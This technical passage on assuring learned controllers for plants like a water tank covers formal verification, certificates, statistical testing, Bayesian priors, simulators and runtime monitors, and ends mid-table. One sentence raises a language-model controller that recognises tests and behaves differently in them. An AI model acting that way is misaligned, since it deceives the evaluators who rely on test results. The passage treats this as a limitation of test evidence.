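| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 63 of 69 |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image recognition, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

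The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some queries on VGGNet-16 let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The transformers are far smaller, but their operations are harder to enclose between straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer task, had also removed the queries that a basic method could easily answer. Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing its outputs. The Relusplitter test set consists of networks rewritten in this way, and α,β-CROWN answered only 78% of its queries.

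The power-flow networks are the closest to critical infrastructure. Grid operators solve the AC optimal power flow problem to choose generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos trained networks to predict the solution. Each load contributes two inputs, the active and reactive power it draws, so the networks' 22 to 402 inputs correspond to grids with 11 to 201 loads. The queries concern four kinds of constraint: power must balance at every node, lines must not carry more than their limit, and generator output and voltage must each stay within bounds. For each kind, the program must prove that no demand within a given range around a normal case causes a violation larger than a set tolerance.

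Of the 69 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 58, found counterexamples in five and left six open. PyRAT, which came third overall, answered 39. The researchers had set the ranges and tolerances so that their own simple search found no violations, so that search had missed the five counterexamples. Each proof shows only that the worst violation is below the tolerance, and the researchers acknowledge that the changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws. The networks also predict settings for a single moment, so even a complete set of proofs wouldn't show that the grid stays stable while its generators move to those settings.

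### Following the plant through time

To cover the closed loop, engineers must include the plant in the calculation. A reachability program starts from all possible initial states and bounds the commands the network could issue from them. It then uses the plant's equations to enclose every state the plant could reach before the next command. This enclosure becomes the starting set for the next step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the period covered.

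On the tank, full pump speed raises the level by 0.5 metres a minute. With one command a minute, a pump that responds at once and nobody drawing water, the two-unit network gives

next e = e − 0.5 · u

If e starts between 0 and 1, then u equals e and the shortfall halves every minute. A program that uses plain intervals loses the link between u and e, so its range grows instead:

| Minute | True range of e (metres) | Range from plain intervals |
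| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.125 | −1.5 to 1 |

After nine minutes the computed range extends to −4.5. If the set point is 6 metres, the program can't rule out that the water reaches 10.5 metres and overflows, although it never actually rises above 6. Such over-approximation is the main obstacle in closed-loop proofs, because each step starts from the previous step's overestimated range.

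Better programs describe the sets with shapes or polynomials that preserve the links between variables, and split the set of starting states into smaller parts. Sasaki and colleagues compared four such programs on twelve simulated tasks. All four took less than four seconds to prove that a car controlled by a network with five 20-unit layers keeps a safe distance for five seconds when the car in front slows down. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there. CROWN-Reach, which is based on α,β-CROWN, split the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full range of starting states.

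Frequent commands make the problem worse. In one task, a cart balancing a pole receives a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 commands in the ten seconds analyzed. CORA succeeded only after each of the starting region's four dimensions was reduced to 40% of its original size, which left less than 3% of the volume. A tank controller that issues one command a minute issues 1,440 in a day, nearly three times as many, although the system it controls is much simpler.

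In another task, a spacecraft has to dock without exceeding a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed grew uncontrollably, and no program proved that the spacecraft would obey the limit from every starting state. JuliaReach proved it for a range of initial velocities half as wide.

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it differently. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. This is probably the competition's most practical lesson for anyone who plans to seek a proof, because they have to choose the training method before they train the network.

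None of the controllers in these tasks had more than 1,000 units, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The tasks were the same as in 2025, and the list of solved tasks changed little. Several programs can verify a small controller over a few seconds of operation, but there is little evidence yet that they can do so for a whole water network or grid.

### Certificates that cover unlimited time

A certificate is a function of the plant's state that changes in the right direction everywhere. If engineers find one, the conclusion holds for any length of time. They don't have to follow the plant step by step, so errors don't build up.

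A Lyapunov function V shows that the plant returns to its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every path:

V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 for every state x other than the target

For the simple tank controller at the start of this report, V = e² works. Since de/dt = −(K/A) · e, dV/dt = −2 · (K/A) · e², which is negative unless e is zero. For the two-unit network with no demand, dV/dt = −e · u, which is negative whenever the level is below the set point. Above the set point, the condition fails because the pump can only fill the tank. The pump is already off, and V stays constant until somebody draws water.

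A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state that shows the plant never becomes unsafe. B must be zero or positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Wherever B is zero or positive, it must also satisfy dB/dt ≥ −α · B. Barrier filters enforce the same condition during operation by correcting commands that break it, whereas a certificate shows that the network's own commands always meet it.

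Take B = 10 − L for the tank, where L is the level and the set point is again 6 metres. B falls fastest when nobody draws water, at a rate of 0.5 · u. Below the set point, u is at most 1 and B is at least 4, so

0.5 · u ≤ 0.5 = 0.125 × 4 ≤ 0.125 · B

Above the set point, u is zero and B can't fall, so the condition holds at every level with α = 0.125, and the tank never overflows under this model. The reachability calculation with plain intervals could not rule out an overflow for even nine minutes.

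On more complicated plants, B and V are harder to guess, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual loop. A learner trains the controller and the certificate on sample states. A verifier searches for a state that breaks the conditions and adds it to the training examples, and the learner tries again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists, or when time runs out. If time runs out, engineers have learned little about safety. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) stresses that failure to find a barrier certificate for a nonlinear system does not show that the system is unsafe.

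The computation needed grows steeply with the number of state variables. A simple verifier checks the conditions at grid points spaced closely enough that the result cannot change between them. If each variable needs 100 values, one variable takes 100 checks and six take 10¹². Branch-and-bound needs far fewer, but the certificates in the 2025 competition still covered at most six state variables. α,β-CROWN answered all twelve queries on certificates for control tasks, proving six and refuting six, so a certificate that has been trained but not verified may well be false.

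Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, apply the approach to plants whose equations are partly unknown. They assume that the equations combine known functions with unknown coefficients, which they calculate from measurements. They then train a controller and a Lyapunov function together and use an SMT solver to look for states that violate either of the two Lyapunov conditions. Very close to the target, the quantities in both conditions approach zero and the solver is too conservative to confirm their signs, so they prove stability there separately, using a linear approximation of the equations. They also build the actuator's limits into the controller and extend the conditions to cover disturbed measurements.

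Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate during operation, which avoids most of the verification work. A plant visits only a tiny part of its state space, so their monitor predicts the region the plant could soon reach and verifies the conditions only there. If the monitor observes the plant at intervals of ε and the emergency response takes time h, each check must cover the next h + 2ε and finish within ε. For a tank observed once a minute and a pump that takes two minutes to stop, each check would cover the next four minutes. They tested the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous and report little computing overhead. The method does not require access to the controller, but the owner gives up the assurance before operation that made proof attractive, and the plant needs a fail-safe response to failed checks.

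### When the plant differs from the model

Every closed-loop proof is about a set of equations, and small differences between those equations and the real plant can matter. In one task reported by Sasaki and colleagues, a network must swing a pendulum into a permitted range of angles within half a second. Three programs proved that it succeeds when the network issues a new command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. A fourth program, immrax, can only model a network that adjusts its command continuously. With only that change, the same network fails, and a simulation shows the pendulum reaching the permitted range too late.

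Learned models of the plant are a further source of error. In the quadrotor stability task, a small network replaces the aircraft's equations with an approximation, so the 68 proofs apply to that approximation. Hu and colleagues' guarantee similarly depends on including the right functions. If the list of functions for a tank omits a leak that grows with water pressure, more data will not add it to the equations. Samari and colleagues note that accurate models are often unavailable and that the gap between a fitted model and the true plant remains hard to quantify. Water tanks are among the easier cases because their equations are simple and engineers can add a margin for demand.

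### When the specification leaves something out

Even if u provably stays between 0 and 1, the network can change the pump's speed so often that the motor overheats. No program checked for this because nobody specified it as a requirement. A stronger verifier would not help, because the problem is in the requirements, as it was with the Boeing 737 MAX.

A program may not check the property that engineers intend. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no well-defined syntax, and each team wrote its own software to read it. Ladner and colleagues report that the programs therefore accepted subtly different versions of the language. The language also could not express sines and cosines, so the power-flow researchers had to build the grid's equations into the neural network under test. A new version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and can express nonlinear properties and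 several networks at once.

### Real numbers, computer arithmetic and faulty verifiers

Many proofs treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network.

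Kaulen and colleagues encountered this in 2025, when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking the property. On one image task, the program NNV came first without the tolerance, with 190 claimed proofs. With the tolerance, the organisers judged 19 of its proofs wrong and it came last. Rounding may not fully explain this, since NNV can also use a statistical method on large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

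Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another program's proof only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed reference environment. One that comes within a ten-thousandth of a violation still earns points but does not refute the proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and point out that the reference environment rounds its numbers too.

A tiny error in a controller matters most where it changes a decision. Suppose the tank's network produces a score and the pump runs when the score is positive. Even if engineers prove that the score is never above zero at readings over 8.3 metres, rounding could make it positive and start the pump. They can instead prove that the score stays below −0.001 and show separately that the total rounding error on the installed computer is always less than 0.001. They must also repeat the proof if they compress the weights to fit a smaller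 processor, because that changes the network.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In 2025, one set of test problems contained only false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to write Vibecheck, the second-placed program in 2026, in two months. That is impressive progress, but a plant owner can't infer from a high score that every proof is right.

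The best remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. An owner then has to trust only the checker. Such proofs can be very long, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a method that removes unnecessary steps. The method made proofs 37% to 82% shorter and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs but do not yet.

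### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to make proof the basis of AI safety in general. Their proposal, "Guaranteed Safe AI", aims for "high-assurance quantitative guarantees" about a system's behaviour. It has three components: a world model that describes the system's surroundings, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification within the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs an associated programme, Safeguarded AI.

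The tank is a small example of the scheme. Its world model consists of the pump's speed and delay, the highest demand and the sensor error. The specification is that the level stays between 2 and 10 metres, and the verifier could be any of the methods above. A guard could also serve as the verifier, since Bloomfield and Rushby count checks during operation as verification.

They credit the proposal with being an exception among AI safety frameworks, most of which offer only weaker assurance, such as testing by simulated attackers. Of eight engineering steps, they find three in the proposal: describing the environment, stating safety requirements and verifying the implementation. They concede that the other five may be implicit. That is the most obvious way to defend the proposal, since nobody can write a sound specification without some analysis of hazards, but they still want the missing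 steps to be explicit.

For controllers, the objection seems right about where the difficulty lies. The ACAS Xu results show that for small networks, exhaustive calculation can partly replace understanding how the network works. But an engineer still has to decide whether consumers or a burst main could ever drain the tank faster than 0.2 metres a minute, because a verifier can produce a valid proof from that figure even if it is wrong.

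## Evidence from testing, simulation and operating hours

A proof about the tank holds only if its figures for demand, delays and sensor error are right, and nobody can prove that they are. Engineers therefore also run the controller, on the plant or in a simulator, and count its failures. Safe controllers rarely fail, so engineers need to know how much evidence of safety a record without failures provides.

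### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a controller fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent. It gets through n demands without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that the true failure probability is below p, engineers need a test that a controller as bad as p would rarely pass. If α is the largest acceptable chance of passing, then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

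Showing with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that a controller's probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 per demand takes n = 29,956 demands without a failure. For a controller that acts continuously, the required failure-free running time is −ln(α) divided by the failure rate. At the same confidence, a claim of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years.

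Modest reliability claims are practical to test. The tank's float switch is allowed to fail on up to 0.0023 of demands, and about 1,300 successful trips would support that claim. At ten minutes a trip, the test takes nine days. A single failure in the 30,000-demand test would raise the number of demands needed to about 47,400.

If developers retrain the network after a failure, the count starts again from zero. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that only statistics can settle whether a trained network works well enough. That claim is too strong for small networks, since researchers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but it fits most larger ones.

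The formula assumes that the tests have the same mix of situations as real service, that they are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. The tank's controller issues 30,000 commands in three weeks, but these amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests because the level hardly changes from one minute to the next. They also don't have the same mix of situations as real service, since three weeks in April include no frozen pipes.

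*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a two-stage sampling test as a condition for deployment. The first stage sets the tolerable failure rate and the range of disturbances. The second samples the network's behaviour within that range, without access to its internals. The resulting certificate is easy to reproduce but does not cover disturbances outside that range.

A controller built on a general language model may also recognise when it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in service.

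### The 1993 arguments

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that the most critical systems need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails about once every 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure on a single computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers running in parallel.

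Debugging does not shorten the required testing time enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Redundant versions do not help either, because testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

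The one exception Butler and Finelli found was for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, which take much less time to test. If a system normally receives one input a minute and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1,900. They thought this would rarely help, because slow systems usually need more computation per input and someone must also judge each answer.

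The water tank is one of these slow systems, and its target is less extreme. If a simulator covers a minute of operation in a tenth of a second, the 3,400 years of testing for a target of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour fall to under six years, or to three weeks on 100 computers. For a plant with simple physics, computing power is then no longer the obstacle, and the result depends on whether the simulator is accurate.

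Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with each observation. For an observer who starts with no useful belief and sees t₀ hours without failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

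After a year without failure, the chance of another failure-free year is 1 in 2, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. An observer who gives even odds of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have been almost that confident before testing began.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a development method's track record with testing helps, but not dramatically. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next product is reliable enough is 11/12. They also warn that a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount, which is a good reason to distrust test hours from before a network's last retraining.

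According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

### Adding prior confidence

The main reply to the 1993 papers is to make better use of what engineers know before testing. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which people tend to choose for mathematical convenience. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs for which they have strong evidence, then calculate the worst result consistent with those beliefs (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

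Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use a single belief, the probability P₀ that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it does have one, it fails with an unknown probability q on each demand. After t demands without failure,

P(no failure in the next T) = [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · (1 − q)ᵗ⁺ᵀ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · (1 − q)ᵗ]

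The method uses whichever q makes this smallest. A system with a large q would probably have failed already, and one with a tiny q is unlikely to fail in the next T demands, so the worst value lies in between. If P₀ is 0.9 and T is five times t, the result is 94%.

Their figures show how far a failure-free year extends confidence, if the owner wants a 95% probability of no failure:

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation that one failure-free year supports |
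| --- | --- |
| 7% | Two weeks |
| 50% | Ten weeks |
| 82% | One year |
| 92% | Five years |
| 93% | Ten years |

The first row is useful even to a doubtful assessor. At the other end of the table, raising prior confidence by less than two percentage points doubles the period, and nobody can measure a belief that precisely. Claims about periods much longer than the observed one therefore depend almost entirely on the prior.

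The gain is similar for self-driving cars. A car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than that driver needs only 69 million such miles.

Doubt about the prior matters more than its headline figure. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) considered a system with a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁷. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻², then

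0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Strigini proposes adding a backup claim that holds even if the first claim is false. If separate evidence limits the failure probability to 10⁻⁴ in that case, the total failure probability falls to about 10⁻⁵. For the tank, that evidence could concern the float switch.

The confidence that testing justifies also depends on whether the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after a long test, assuming independence can give the most optimistic confidence that an assessor's beliefs allow. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that failure-free runs can eventually lower confidence when the prior evidence is weak. A very long run of successes may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that results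 come in streaks and the failures are still to come.

### Where the prior could come from

For conventional software, the prior comes from knowing how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine-learned components. Bishop and colleagues largely agree, finding a substantial probability of zero faults plausible for very simple systems but generally not for control functions that depend heavily on machine learning.

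Assessors can instead state a weaker belief, for example that the failure probability is probably below one in 1,000. In the worst case, the true probability is exactly one in 1,000, so even a billion failure-free demands would not support a claim of a lower one unless other evidence justified a stronger belief.

A few opaque components can have a better prior. If a program has proved that a small network always commands "stop" above 8.3 metres, engineers have good reason to think that the network never breaks this rule, though the verifier, the arithmetic or the rule itself could still be wrong. For most learned controllers, the prior has to come from the guard. Bishop and colleagues think that safety monitors in simple, controlled surroundings could plausibly be simple enough and well enough verified to support such a prior, and the tank's guard is simpler than most. The resulting claim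 covers the tank with its guard, not the reliability of the network alone.

### Extending operation step by step

Bishop and colleagues use these results to plan gradual deployment, or "bootstrapping". An owner starts on a small scale, and each period without a mishap justifies expanding. Suppose a water company with 92% prior confidence runs a guarded controller on one tank for a year without a mishap. It can then expect, with 95% probability, five more tank-years without one. If it immediately installs the controller on 20 tanks, it will use up those five tank-years in three months.

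The pace of expansion therefore matters. In one of their examples, a mining company runs five autonomous vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period it can be confident about drops to 10 months when the expansion begins. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below about 15 months.

The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. An upgrade breaks this assumption unless engineers can show that it did not reduce safety. Twenty tanks may also have demand patterns that the first tank did not have. A single mishap eliminates the calculated confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe system should not have had a mishap.

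Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, rejects the approach for public roads. His *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that it exposes other road users to undue risk, whether the argument for safety relies on accumulated testing or on a belief that the software is "probably perfect". Phased releases of updates have the same problem. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". Koopman would build confidence step by step in the safety case, the argument that the vehicle is safe, rather than in the vehicle's testing record.

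Much of this dispute is about who bears the risk while there is still little evidence. Given the prior, the formula can be used to calculate that risk, but not to decide whether anyone should have to accept it. The objection applies fully to a power grid, where the first mistake could black out a city. It is weaker for a tank with an independent float switch, because the switch would trip the system before an early mistake by the network caused an accident.

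The value of operating hours as evidence also depends on what the logs record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records a failure but not which kind, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data conservatively. A water company that wants to use its operating hours as evidence should therefore record every override, along with the levels and demand at the time.

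### Making rare failures more frequent

Most simulated days are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous days more common in the simulator and corrects for this in the result. If f is the real probability of a situation and g is its probability in the simulator, each failure counts f/g instead of 1:

estimated failure probability = (sum of f/g over all failures) / (number of simulated days)

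Suppose a main bursts on one day in 10,000, and the simulator makes it burst on half of the simulated days. Each failure on a burst day has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 1,000 simulated days end with the tank below its fire reserve, all after a burst, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one failure in 100,000 days. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million days to produce 50 failures.

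The saving is real, but the estimate depends on f. If mains actually burst ten times as often as assumed, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. The estimate also omits any kind of failure that the simulator cannot produce. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated models or detailed data.

Adaptive search looks for failures without estimating their probability. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) applies it to a drone that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the drone's position from camera images, and a simple conventional controller steers. A program called SYSAI runs a few simulations, fits a statistical model to the results, and chooses the next test where the model predicts the border between safe and unsafe behaviour.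 Each run down the runway takes about three minutes, so well-chosen tests save a lot of time.

In a comparison of two networks, one had a small bias on one side of the centre line, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily in the closed loop because the steering controller tolerated the errors. Tests of the network alone would have made the second look worse than it was in use. In other plants, small errors can build up from one command to the next, so the same tests can make a network look better than it is in use.

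A search that finds no failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because it deliberately tests untypical cases. Searches can still find failures that ordinary runs miss, as the attack algorithm did on the microgrid.

### Counting active neurons

In conventional software, testers often measure which lines of code their tests have executed. Neuron coverage is the equivalent for networks, the share of units that at least one test has activated. The two-unit pump network shows how little it can mean. A single test with the water 1.5 metres below the set point activates both units, giving 100% coverage. Now suppose training had produced this network instead:

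u = 2 · ReLU(e) − 4 · ReLU(e − 1)

At e = 1.5, both units are active and it also gives the correct answer, full speed. At e = 2, when the tank needs even more water, it stops the pump.

Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), generated tests that deliberately raised neuron coverage. The higher-coverage tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some outputs over others. High coverage is therefore poor evidence of safety, though low coverage may still indicate that a test set is narrow.

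### Simulators, real hardware and shadow running

Errors in a simulator can affect every result it produces. Suppose three weeks of simulation on 100 computers support a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the simulated figure. More hours in the same simulator cannot bring it below 10⁻⁶, because they do not reduce the chance of an omission.

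Learned controllers make this worse because training adapts them to the simulator. If the simulated pump starts instantly, a network can learn to wait until the water falls to 2.1 metres before starting it, and still pass every test in that simulator. On the real tank, the pump takes two minutes to start, and demand in that time can lower the water by another 0.4 metres to 1.7 metres, which is below the fire reserve.

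The only remedy is to compare the simulator with the plant. Such comparisons are rare, but measurements exist for the path-following robot described earlier. With the shortest lookahead, the real robot strayed 3.5 times as far as it had in a simulator that included wheel slip and sensor noise. With longer lookaheads, it strayed 1.4 to 1.9 times as far. Engineers therefore could not have used the gap measured at one lookahead to correct the simulator's results at the others.

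A digital twin is a simulator that engineers keep in step with one plant by feeding it live measurements. These updates can hide errors in the simulator. If the tank's twin assumes a drain of 0.2 metres a minute and the true figure is 0.4, its level drifts only 0.2 metres between one-minute updates, no more than the sensor error. After ten minutes without updates, it is 2 metres off. Engineers should therefore judge a twin by predictions that look at least as far ahead as those they intend to rely on, and in the conditions that matter. For example, a year of accurate predictions without a burst main does not validate the twin's predictions for a burst.

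Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computer to a simulated plant. It can reveal late commands, rounding differences and badly formatted messages, none of which appear when the network runs inside the simulator. Because the control computer runs at its normal speed, engineers can't speed up these tests to cover millions of hours, as they can in pure simulation. Any error in the simulated plant's physics also remains.

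In shadow running, the learned controller receives live data from the plant, but its commands are only logged while the old controller stays in charge. The inputs are real and the risk is close to zero, so this is probably the best first step on a working plant. Shadow running does not test the closed loop. For example, if the old controller stops a pump when the water level is at 6 metres and the learned controller would have kept it running, the level falls, and the next reading comes from a situation the learned controller might never have created.

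Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a guard intervenes does not show that the intervention was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, which again requires a simulator.

Averages over months of operation can also hide situations in which the controller fails more often. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates failure probabilities separately for each operating situation. This gives a more accurate picture but leaves less data for each estimate. If 1% of 30,000 failure-free demands came during storms, only 300 demands cover storms, which supports an upper bound on the failure probability of about 1% instead of one in 10,000.

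### Guarantees from a sample, and changing data

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a model's output without any knowledge of how the model works. Suppose a network forecasts the tank's level an hour ahead. Engineers collect n forecasts that played no part in training, sort their errors by size, and use the k-th smallest as the margin:

k = (n + 1) · (1 − ε), rounded up

With 199 forecasts and ε = 5%, k is 190. If the 190th smallest error is 0.3 metres, the next forecast will be within 0.3 metres with a probability of at least 95%. This assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, and in the first 190 it is at most 0.3 metres.

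The number of calibration cases, n, also limits the claim because ε cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A limit of one in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 cases. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) gives the same minimum for a method that decides whether a robot should carry out a proposed action or abstain. The paper describes its limit as applying to the actions the robot carries out, but the formula limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including abstentions. A robot that usually abstains might therefore exceed the limit on the few actions it carries out.

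Samari and colleagues count scenario-based methods among the statistical guarantees for systems without a reliable model. Here engineers choose a design that works in N randomly sampled scenarios. For convex problems, a class that excludes ordinary network training, the chosen design fails in at most a share ε of new scenarios, with confidence 1 − β, if

sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

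where d is the number of values that the engineers adjust and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. If they adjust only the level at which the backup starts the pump, d is 1 and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the formula for failure-free testing again. With ε = 1% and 95% confidence, they need 299 independent days of demand records. Adjusting a second value raises this to 473, because a more flexible design can fit the sample more closely without working as well on new days.

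Both guarantees depend on new cases coming from the same source as the sample. Suppose a factory opens, and on the 10% of days when it draws heavily, half the forecasts miss by more than the margin. If the others still miss 5% of the time, the overall share of misses is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

This is almost twice the promised limit, and the misses are concentrated on the days when the tank is most likely to run low. The controller itself can cause such a change. If engineers calibrated the forecasts while the old controller kept the tank between 4 and 7 metres, and the new controller fills it to 8 metres every night, the calibration no longer covers the tank's operating levels.

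## Unfamiliar conditions, retraining and human takeover

A new factory, or a controller that fills the tank higher than before, can make months of test results unreliable even when every component works normally. To detect such changes, engineers add a monitor that compares current conditions with those in which they trained and tested the controller. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes three problems that a monitor can look for: the plant may be outside its stated operating conditions, the input may differ from the training data, or the model's output may be wrong. Any of these can happen without the others.

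### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A range check tests whether each measurement, taken separately, lies within set limits. Some limits, such as the tank's maximum drain rate of 0.2 metres a minute, come from the operating envelope. Others come from the training data. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each training image, including brightness, and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%.

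Range checks miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. A distance score takes in several measurements and puts out one number, which shows how far they are from the training average, given how they normally vary together. For two measurements, a and b standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ,

z = (a² − 2ρ·a·b + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose outflow and temperature have a correlation of 0.9 because the town uses more water in hot weather. On a hot day, both may be 1.5 standard deviations above average, which gives z = 2.4. If a main bursts on a cold day, outflow may be 1.5 standard deviations above average and temperature 1.5 below, which gives z = 45. Each value would pass a range check on both days. If normal readings follow a bell curve, a threshold of 13.8 for z flags one normal reading in 1,000.

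A density score measures how little training data lies near the current input x:

score = −log p(x), where p(x) = (1/n) · sum of K(x − xᵢ) over the n training points xᵢ

K is a function that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides. If the training data come only from midwinter and midsummer, a mild spring day may lie exactly at their average. Its distance score is zero, but its density score is high because no training day was like it. Density estimates get worse as the number of measured variables grows.

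Ensemble disagreement is the variance among the predictions of several models trained on different samples of the data. The variance tends to be higher for inputs with few similar training examples. But if the models make the same error, the variance stays low.

A consistency check compares what the plant does with what physics predicts. On the tank, it takes in the pump's inflow, the metered outflow and the level. Let eₜ be how much further the level fell in minute t than the flows predict. A cumulative sum adds up these differences, less a small allowance k:

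gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

The level sensor errs by at most 0.2 metres either way, so its errors can add at most 0.4 metres to the total, however long the sum runs. With accurate flow meters and a threshold of 0.4 metres, there are no false alarms. If the tank cracks and loses 0.03 metres a minute, the leak is too slow to detect from any single reading, but with k at 0.01 the alarm comes after about 20 minutes, when 0.6 metres of water has gone.

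The other scores have no such physical limit. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) sets most thresholds at a high percentile of the scores from normal operation.

### Missed detections and false alarms

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a learned controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine faults, such as sensor noise, a stuck engine and gradual wear, and ran 20 flights with each fault. The table shows how many normal readings each detector flags if its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. The delays are measured using each detector's own threshold, which is usually higher.

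| Detector | Normal readings flagged at 95% detection | Average delay in steps (334 means no alarm) |
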